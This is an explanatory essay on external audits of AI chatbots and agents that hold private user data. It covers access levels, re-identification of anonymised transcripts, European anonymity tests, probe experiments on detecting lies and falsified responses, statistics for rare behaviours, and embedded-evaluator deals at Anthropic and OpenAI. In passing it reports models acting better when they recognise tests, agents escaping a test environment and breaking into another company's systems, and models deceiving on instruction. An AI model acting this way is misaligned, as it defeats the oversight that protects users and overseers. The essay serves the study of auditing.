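# External auditing of AI systems that handle private user data

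## What the auditor needs to see and why it is closed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in conversation. AI agents run on the same kind of model but can also open web pages, search a mailbox and fill in forms. Both handle material that people never meant strangers to see, such as medical worries and other people's letters. In an external audit, a person or body independent of the company behind such a system examines it and reports the findings. Just as a financial auditor needs to see a company's accounts, an auditor of these systems needs to see private conversations, which outsiders have no general right to read.

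Definitions of an audit differ in how much access they assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It divides this work into verification, which confirms or refutes a particular claim, such as a company's promise to delete chats within 30 days, and evaluation, which measures a property, such as how often a chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) assumes less access. Its third-party auditor is typically a researcher or journalist who has no ties to the organisation and often has to work without its help. This broader definition fits the field better, since Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products.

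Companies also monitor their own systems, and their staff see far more than any outsider. But outsiders rarely learn the results of internal audits and do not regard them as independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). Outside experts may carry out pre-release testing, but the public has not yet used the model, so there are no users' conversations to examine. Certification checks a system against fixed requirements and ends in a mark of approval. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, an independent organisation known as a notified body may examine the documentation and procedures of certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. The requirements may not cover whether a chatbot misleads the people who confide in it.

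### What a conversation and a task leave behind

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a week of low-sugar dinners and uploads a blood test so that it can adjust the recipes. The developer then holds her prompt, the file and the reply alongside her account record. OpenAI's *Privacy policy* lists name, date of birth, payment information and transaction history among the account data, and prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from connected services among the content. If memory is on, the system may also store a note that she avoids sugar and use it in later conversations. The note can be more sensitive than anything she typed. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher, gives a very similar example in Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, in which a system may class someone as medically vulnerable based on a request for heart-friendly recipes. Some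 users also connect their electronic health records, an option described in OpenAI's *Health privacy policy*.

The same woman now asks an agent to move a dinner with two colleagues and book a new table. The agent searches her mailbox, opens a thread in which one colleague says he is ill, reads an attached calendar and fills in a form on the restaurant's site. Each step is a tool call, a request from the model to another program, and the record of the task can contain both the request and the result. It can therefore contain the calendar and the messages of the colleague, who never used the agent or agreed to its terms. The record can also include images. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's agent takes screenshots of its virtual browser to see where to click, but does not capture passwords that the user types while controlling the browser.

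The developer holds most of this, but the mail provider has the original messages and the restaurant has the booking. If the woman had used a chatbot that her employer built on a developer's model, the employer might keep its own logs, and different rules would apply. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, for example, does not cover content that the company processes for business customers, which falls under their contracts. An auditor may therefore need the customer's permission as well as the developer's.

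Chat records also get deleted. OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already de-identified, according to its *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. For agent chats and their screenshots, the limit is 90 days after deletion, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Temporary chats never enter the user's history, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. An auditor investigating August complaints in December may find few records left, and those records probably under-represent users who were upset or embarrassed enough to delete their chats.

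In 2025, King's team read 28 privacy documents from six US developers and found that all six used chats for training by default. Some kept chats indefinitely, and some let people review transcripts. External auditors lack the permission that some of the companies' own reviewers already have.

### Who wants what kept secret

A user wants her conversations to stay unread. So does a colleague whose emails are in her mailbox, but nobody will think to ask him. A business customer wants to protect its clients' files and often the hidden instructions it wrote for the chatbot. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, list the developer's reasons as users' privacy, the security of the system and intellectual property, and accept all three as legitimate. Zaccour and colleagues also accept the privacy concern but warn that it can become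 an excuse for a lack of transparency. Their warning is reasonable, because a company that lets its own reviewers read chats cannot credibly argue that nobody should ever read them.

Auditors also need to keep some information secret. If a developer learns the test questions, it can train the model on them, which makes a good score meaningless. Some questions, such as those on biological weapons, are dangerous in themselves. Beers and Toner describe a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tested a way to protect both sides' secrets. The setup hid the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and the model weights from the institute, and either side could veto any computation. Once everything was set up, the evaluation took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were public too, so the trial tested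 the procedure without any real secrets at stake.

### Why testing before release cannot replace real use

Unlike a later audit, pre-release testing can stop a harm before anyone suffers it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

Still, evaluators have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Independent evaluations often need 20 days or more, according to a voluntary standard in the field. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and may behave better when they do. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models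 believe nobody is watching.

More days of testing would help with the first problem and perhaps a little with the second, but the testers still wouldn't be real users. A tester has to imagine being a lonely teenager or a man who has stopped taking his medication, and usually starts each conversation with no history. A real user may come back every evening for months to a system that remembers her. The system's replies then depend on that history, so a set of single questions can't reproduce them. Brundage and colleagues put emotional dependence on AI in its own risk category because it arises from the interaction between people and systems. Developers also update the model, the software around it and its instructions, so a finding that was accurate at the time of the test can become misleading within days or weeks.

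Test results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to know whether they hold outside the test setting, but he also thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some distant goal. Records of real use also have a weakness that tests do not. They show what the chatbot wrote and what the user wrote next, but not how an otherwise identical user would have responded to a different answer.

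### Seeing the model and seeing its use

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Most third-party evaluations work this way. To test whether a chatbot flatters people, for example, an auditor might submit the same bad poem 200 times, half as her own work and half as a stranger's, and compare the reviews.

White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while producing a reply. The auditor could then check whether some internal signal differs between the two sets of reviews, even when the wording looks equally polite. Brundage and colleagues also describe an intermediate level, gray-box access, where the evaluator gets, for example, the model's intermediate reasoning or a sample of internal logs.

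White-box access to a model does not necessarily include records of how people use it. An auditor who has all the weights still cannot tell how many people asked for medical advice last week or what the model told them. Brundage and colleagues list system logs and user complaints separately from model internals. Even embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company, need to know whether their access extends to users' conversations.

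### Why removing names is not enough

Stripping out names, addresses and account numbers before giving data to an auditor protects users poorly, even when the data is in tables. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites a well-known estimate from 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. Free text is worse, because any sentence can identify a person without naming them, as in "I run the only veterinary practice on the island."

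Anthropic provided an unintended test in December 2025, when it published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), gave a model web search and asked it to match the projects that scientists described with published papers. Of 24 transcripts that mentioned a specific project, 6 led to a person. Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, but that includes cases where the search only narrowed the identity to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities to check against, so neither figure gives the real rate.

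Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own pages, so the correct identities were known. The five strongest of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48% of cases. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the transcripts that models had identified, and at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them.

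These people are unusually easy to find, and counting a success whenever "at least one model" succeeds is generous, so the percentages don't give the odds for an ordinary chatbot user. The masking result deserves more weight. Deleting names seldom hides someone who is findable in the first place. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, but it suits auditors poorly because the falsified details may be the evidence they need.

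### Totals, and the three tests of anonymity

Aggregation means releasing totals instead of records, for example that 412 of 10,000 conversations concerned medication. Totals can still reveal information about individuals. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five on one team cost €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Totals also limit what an auditor can learn. In simulated audits, Zaccour and colleagues found that group statistics could show accurately whether an algorithm treated groups differently, but left the auditor unable to investigate why.

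Other techniques aim to provide evidence without releasing the records. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, usually by adding random noise. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

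Whether the output of any such method counts as anonymous in Europe is what the EDPB's guidelines address. They are a draft of 7 July 2026, open for comment until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). To identify people, in the board's sense, takes no name. It is enough to distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The draft contains three tests:

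- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of attributes that belongs to one individual. On a street full of black suits and full of dogs, the only person in a black suit with a dog is isolated. Nearly every conversation of any length is unique, so raw transcripts fail at once.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can connect the data with another dataset about the same person, as the law firm puts it in McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. A table of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode is at risk if someone else holds those details next to names.
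- **No Inference.** The data support no specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. A nameless phone track that spends every night in one residential building and every working day in one office gives away a home and a workplace. Guessing that Connor likes green because green is a popular colour does not count, since the guess relies on nothing about Connor.

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis and may still qualify, because the law requires only that the risk be insignificant in practice, not zero. But the protection has to work for everyone in the dataset.

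Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. An agency that analyses customer records on a retailer's behalf has to treat them as personal data if the retailer can identify the customers, whereas the EDPB would assess an independent research institute by its own means of identification. By the same reasoning, an auditor who works on the company's instructions would be treated as having the company's ability to identify users, while an independent auditor might hold the same file as anonymous data. The file would not be anonymous if a web search could identify the users, since the EDPB counts web searches among the possible means of identification and expects AI agents to make them cheaper. A contractual promise not to identify users would not be enough, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one and accepts it only as a complement to technical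 protection.

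## Deciding what to measure and how much access it needs

Before asking for private conversations, an auditor needs a question she can use them to answer. The worry that a system manipulates lonely users is reasonable but too vague to confirm or refute by counting. She first has to decide which behaviour to count, in what unit, among which users, over what period, and how much of it would be cause for concern.

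### From a worry to a question

"Manipulates" is too broad to count. An auditor could instead count cases where a user says she has to go and the chatbot tries to make her feel guilty or claims that it will be lonely without her. Two people who read the same transcript would usually agree on whether that happened, but they could not tell from it whether the chatbot changed how much time she spends with her friends. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests that research on how people interact with AI might need anonymised usage data or trials with human participants.

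The choice of unit can change the measured rate a lot. Suppose 100 users hold 1,000 conversations in a month, and the chatbot sends them 20,000 messages. It uses guilt in 40 messages, which fall in 20 conversations, all with the same five users. The rate is then 0.2% of messages, 2% of conversations or 5% of users. A company could truthfully publish the first figure while a critic truthfully publishes the last. The worry is about people, so users are the natural unit, but to count users the auditor has to link each person's conversations, which is more intrusive than sampling conversations one at a time.

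Identifying the population is harder, because account records don't show who is lonely. The auditor can count people who mention loneliness to the chatbot, which misses lonely users who don't mention it, or recruit volunteers who fill in a questionnaire and share their chats. She also has to choose the product. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude or Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, not from business customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Findings from such a sample don't extend to employer-provided chatbots.

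The pilot covered a fixed window in April and May 2026. One of the groups, METR, is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its window spanned the release of a new Claude model so that it could compare use before and after. An auditor who suspects that an update made a chatbot clingier would also want data from before and after the update.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a claim, for example that the behaviour occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations, and rejects it only if her data would be very unlikely were the claim true. She should set this threshold before she sees the data. Otherwise she could choose one that makes the result look good or bad. The threshold should also reflect how many people use the system, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces a thousand cases a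 day in a system with a million daily conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators sent.

If a language model does the counting, the audit also needs a way to record that a conversation contains nothing relevant. In the pilot, Claude read each conversation and answered a fixed set of questions that the researchers had written. Anthropic warned them that a model asked for a judgement on every conversation will supply one. In its hypothetical example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that somebody dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Similarly, a model asked *how* the chatbot manipulated each user could report manipulation in every conversation. Anthropic recommends either offering a "nothing notable" answer or first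 filtering the conversations with a separate classifier.

The worry has now become roughly the question of whether, in April and May, the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty or claimed to be lonely in more than 1 in 1,000 conversations where an adult user of the consumer app had mentioned being lonely and then tried to end the conversation.

### What each kind of access can show

The auditor's possible routes to an answer run from the access that any member of the public has to the access of an employee.

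| Route | What it can show | What it leaves open | Whose information it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts on the public product | How the chatbot treats a simulated user, such as a scripted lonely person | How many real users meet the behaviour | Nobody's, if the script is invented |
| Direct black-box access to the model | Rates over thousands of repeated prompts | The influence of the app's own instructions, memory and real users | Nobody's, if the prompts are invented |
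| Data donation | Real conversations, including long histories | Whether donors resemble other users | Donors' and that of people they wrote about |
| Questions put to the company's logs, with only totals in return | The share of real conversations with a given feature | Whether the model that sorted the conversations judged them correctly | Sampled users', as far as totals reveal anything |
| Real records in a secure environment | The conversations behind a total, and the classifier's mistakes | Effects on users, and chats that the company has deleted | Sampled users' and that of people they mention |
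| White-box access to the model | Internal signals that the wording of a reply hides | How people use the model | The company's, and users' too if the auditor replays real chats |
| Embedded evaluator with employee-like access | Logs, incident reports and internal decisions | Whatever the agreement excludes | Users', staff's and business customers' |

Auditors can use these routes in a different order. An auditor might find a pattern with test accounts and then ask for totals from the logs to see how common it is. Brundage and colleagues treat black-box access with permissive usage limits as a minimum for verifying safety and security claims. For some claims, they also want auditors to see versions of the system that the company will not release, along with internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs.

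Working inside the company does not guarantee that an auditor can query the relevant model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only external investigation was by three METR researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The researchers could not query the main model involved. An auditor with a few thousand well-chosen queries to that model might have learned some things that they could not.

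### Trading access against data and compute

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access strikes a good balance, because it protects trade secrets and private data and makes audits easier to standardise. Other researchers consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit. In one exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to black-box access did not. Cen also co-wrote the newer paper, which tests how much an auditor could gain from more data or computing power instead of deeper access.

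The experiment gives a simulated auditor varying amounts of access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's final output. Higher levels add a numerical score of the model's confidence, then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting nearest the output and working back towards the input. Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has. Compute is the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on every combination of the three, 64 times each, with eight draws of the data and eight random starts per draw.

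The researchers then drew level curves, which join combinations of resources that perform equally well. If one curve joins "much access, little data" to "little access, much data", the auditor can substitute one for the other. If adding a resource never moves her to a better curve, she can do without it. Drawing the curves requires every level of access and the right answers, so the method can help plan audits in general, but an auditor couldn't run it on a closed system. A better-designed probe might also perform better with the same resources.

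**Fairness gaps.** In the first task, the auditor estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The largest possible gap is 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five input features, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

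This result is expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already has. Compute may have helped partly because the set-up required a network to learn from examples how to compare two averages, whereas an auditor could subtract one from the other.

In real audits, the quality of the data also matters. Zaccour and colleagues found in their simulated audits that incomplete data made auditors more likely to underestimate disparities, and that synthetic records, generated to resemble the real ones, tended to hide them. Even a large amount of synthetic data is therefore not an adequate substitute for access to the real records.

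**Falsified responses.** The second task is to detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. This test used 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, the simulated developer looked for a similar input on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and reported that response. A yes or no alone contains no trace of the input that produced it, so an auditor who saw only the predictions scored an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, no matter how many queries or how large a probe she used.

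Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, adding the confidence score raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With all of these, the AUROC was about 0.69, well short of reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

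Detection also depends on how well the developer cheats. In a variant where the developer chose the closest input with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence, an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the confidence score alone. When it cheated, the developer handed over genuine activations from the wrong input, and a company that fabricated activations would be harder to catch.

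**Lies.** The third task uses four real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a public collection that labels each reply as honest or a lie. In the training set, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and otherwise answers that question correctly. The average AUROC for the largest probe was as follows.

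| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the auditor did slightly worse (0.90) than with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92). Even the 0.90 depends on word probabilities, which users of an ordinary chat app never see. Each hidden layer after the first added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. If these results held generally, a company could give an auditor one layer's activations and keep the rest of the model private.

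However, results varied between models in ways the averages don't show. With only the text and a smaller probe, the AUROC was 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also the exception to the trade-off, since 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a higher AUROC (0.88) than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.85). A rule about access based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

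The probes also scored well only on the kind of lie in their training data. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately picked a wrong answer to one, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberately wrong multiple-choice answers, it was 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, no better than chance. Training on more transcripts lowered the AUROC of probes with hidden-layer access by an average of 0.015 to 0.028 on these new kinds of lie.

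One likely reason is that the probes learned to recognise the order to deceive. They never received the hidden instructions, but the model had processed them when it produced the activations, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that traces may remain. A chatbot that misleads a lonely user in an ordinary conversation probably hasn't been ordered to do so. The 0.67 is therefore a better guide than the 0.99 to what an auditor could expect, though even the 0.67 comes from benchmark questions.

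The first two tasks used tiny classifiers on synthetic data and the third used open-weight models on one kind of audit, so the exact exchange rates shouldn't go into a regulation. None of the tasks involved private conversations. The auditor used queries that could be made up or transcripts that already had correct labels, whereas in real logs somebody first has to decide which replies were lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to deployment logs and internal documents. Their broader conclusion, that the right access depends on the question, is still sound. An auditor can learn a lot about fairness from outside the system but has little chance of detecting falsified answers from outputs alone.

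### Counting a rare behaviour

An auditor with access to logs still faces a statistical problem. Suppose the auditor runs a classifier over 250,000 conversations, about as many as each group had in Anthropic's pilot, to find a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 of them. There are then 250 real cases. The classifier flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of the other conversations (its specificity).

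The classifier flags 225 real cases and about 2,500 (1%) of the 249,750 ordinary conversations. Only one in 12 of these roughly 2,720 flagged conversations shows the behaviour, so an auditor who reported the raw share would give a rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. If she used this classifier as the filter that Anthropic recommends, more than 90% of the conversations that passed through would still be ordinary, so the next question would also need its "nothing notable" option.

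A standard correction exists, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade text. The flagged share is a mixture of real cases caught and ordinary cases wrongly flagged:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence gives

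prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, which is 0.001. The formula recovers the true rate of 1 in 1,000 if the auditor knows the classifier's error rates exactly.

If the true specificity is 98.9% but she still believes it is 99%, the classifier flags about 2,970 conversations and the formula returns 2.1 per 1,000, more than double the true rate. If the true specificity is 99.1%, the classifier flags about 2,470, which is fewer than the number of false alarms she expects, so the formula returns a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero in such cases, which here would mean reporting no cases when there are 250. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If she believed sensitivity was 80% when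 it was actually 90%, her estimate would rise only from 1.0 to 1.13 per 1,000.

The difficulty arises because the behaviour is rare. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a worse classifier, with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity, to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and correcting for its errors raised that only to 26.5%, because a few false alarms have little effect on the estimate when about a quarter of the cases are real.

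### How many conversations somebody has to read

To measure the classifier's specificity, people have to read conversations to confirm that they do not show the behaviour, then count how many the classifier flags. Measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 40,000 such conversations. Even with that many, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which also includes the chance variation in the main sample, is about 1.0 ± 1.2 per 1,000, so the auditor could not rule out that the behaviour never happens.

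Adding more conversations to the main sample would barely reduce the error. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which deals with the same problem in COVID-19 antibody surveys, splits the error into parts due to sensitivity, specificity and the main sample. In the auditor's case, specificity contributes by far the most, so extra checking should go there.

If somebody may read 40,000 randomly chosen private conversations, however, the auditor hardly needs the classifier. About 40 of them would show the behaviour, and a count by careful readers would give 1.0 ± 0.3 per 1,000, four times as precise as the corrected estimate. Reading only the 2,720 flagged conversations would be less work. It would find the 225 real cases among them, and dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives 250. The auditor would still need a separate source for the sensitivity, because the 25 missed cases lie among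 more than 247,000 unflagged conversations, about 1 in 10,000. The readers would also see about 2,500 private conversations that did not show the behaviour.

In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers never saw a raw conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when no one can read the chats. The researchers instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that skews towards casual and creative use. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

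An auditor could measure her classifier's specificity on public chats in the same way, and Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased even if the behaviour is more common in one collection than in the other. But the correction requires the classifier to make mistakes at the same rate in both collections. For a behaviour this rare, the rates must match to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and she can't safely assume they do when comparing casual public chats with intimate private ones.

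A stricter classifier would help more. One that caught only half the real cases but wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations would flag about 150 conversations, 125 of them real. With the same 40,000 checked negatives and a known sensitivity, the estimate would be about 1.0 ± 0.3 per 1,000. For rare behaviour, it is worth giving up a lot of sensitivity to avoid false alarms. If a classifier is poor on both counts, its errors can't be corrected for, because the formula's denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes very unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes.

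Measuring a change is also easier than measuring an absolute rate. If the auditor applies the same classifier before and after a model update, its false alarms largely cancel out, and a jump in the flagged share suggests a real change. This assumes that the new model's style does not cause more classifier errors than the old one's did, so the auditor would need to have somebody read examples from both to check.

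### When the auditor finds nothing

Suppose instead that careful readers find no cases in a random sample. The true rate may still be above zero. If the behaviour occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of "less than 1 in 1,000", she needs about 3,000 conversations with no cases.

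Common safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 1 in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, the limit is 1 in 701. At that rate, a model receiving a million similar requests a day would still fail more than 1,400 times.

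The conversations also have to be independent. Three thousand chats from 50 heavy users provide much less information than 3,000 from different people, because a chatbot that behaves well towards someone in one conversation will probably do so in the next.

Above all, the bound assumes that the auditor would have noticed the behaviour. If her method catches one case in five, 3/n becomes 15/n. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports roughly that detection rate for a language model that checked agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch the checker flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that no correction could recover the true rate from that result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatments, gives the same 3/n bound and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients.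 An audit of 3,000 first conversations would miss a chatbot that grows possessive only after three months of nightly conversations.

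## Getting permission through contracts, law and courts

An auditor who suspects that a chatbot grows possessive over three months needs to see three months of conversations. Users can volunteer their own, but the auditor needs the company's agreement, a law that overrides its refusal, or a court order to see anyone else's. Auditors have mostly gained access to AI companies by agreement, which gives the company being audited a large say in what they see and publish.

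### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator that month, but had not yet decided what Faculty could see and how it would report, according to Reuters. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

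NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) report METR's terms at Anthropic. Of the four OpenAI agreements, Apollo's has the most detailed public terms. They appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

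| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices, using tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Four claims about whether models try to undermine their developer's control |
| Team and duration | Six people; NDTV gives no end date | Six people for four months |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
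| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including the questions that Apollo could not assess |
| Payment | Not in NDTV's report | Not in Apollo's published summary of terms |
| User conversations | Customer data is off limits | Not among the resources that OpenAI lists |

Neither agreement clearly gives the evaluators access to users' conversations. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data among the material Anthropic may redact from METR's reports, which would imply that METR sees it first. The stricter version, in which staff may not discuss customer data with METR, is probably right because Infobae takes it from Anthropic's own post. None of the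 three reports defines customer data, but the term very likely includes subscribers' chats.

OpenAI's position is less clear. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of shared resources, which includes model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. The list does not mention users' chats, but King's team at Stanford found that all six developers it studied trained on chats by default, so the training data could include some chats.

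The planned work doesn't depend on them. Apollo will examine training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of its models. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. An auditor studying lonely users would need a different arrangement, such as the one behind Anthropic's pilot with conversation logs.

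An evaluator that depends on one company's fees has a reason to please it. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. At OpenAI, Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

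### How close this comes to an employee's access

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

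Apollo's terms give it narrower access. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee outside that group approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

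Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a log that shows the gap. If OpenAI refused to confirm, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but when no record exists, it also lets OpenAI decide whether its own employees' statements can be published.

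Even so, Apollo can query unreleased models and examine training runs along with the models' reasoning and rewards, which outside testers rarely get to do. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for this, since nobody forced the company to invite credible evaluators, but he agrees that the access falls short of the pledge.

### Who controls the report

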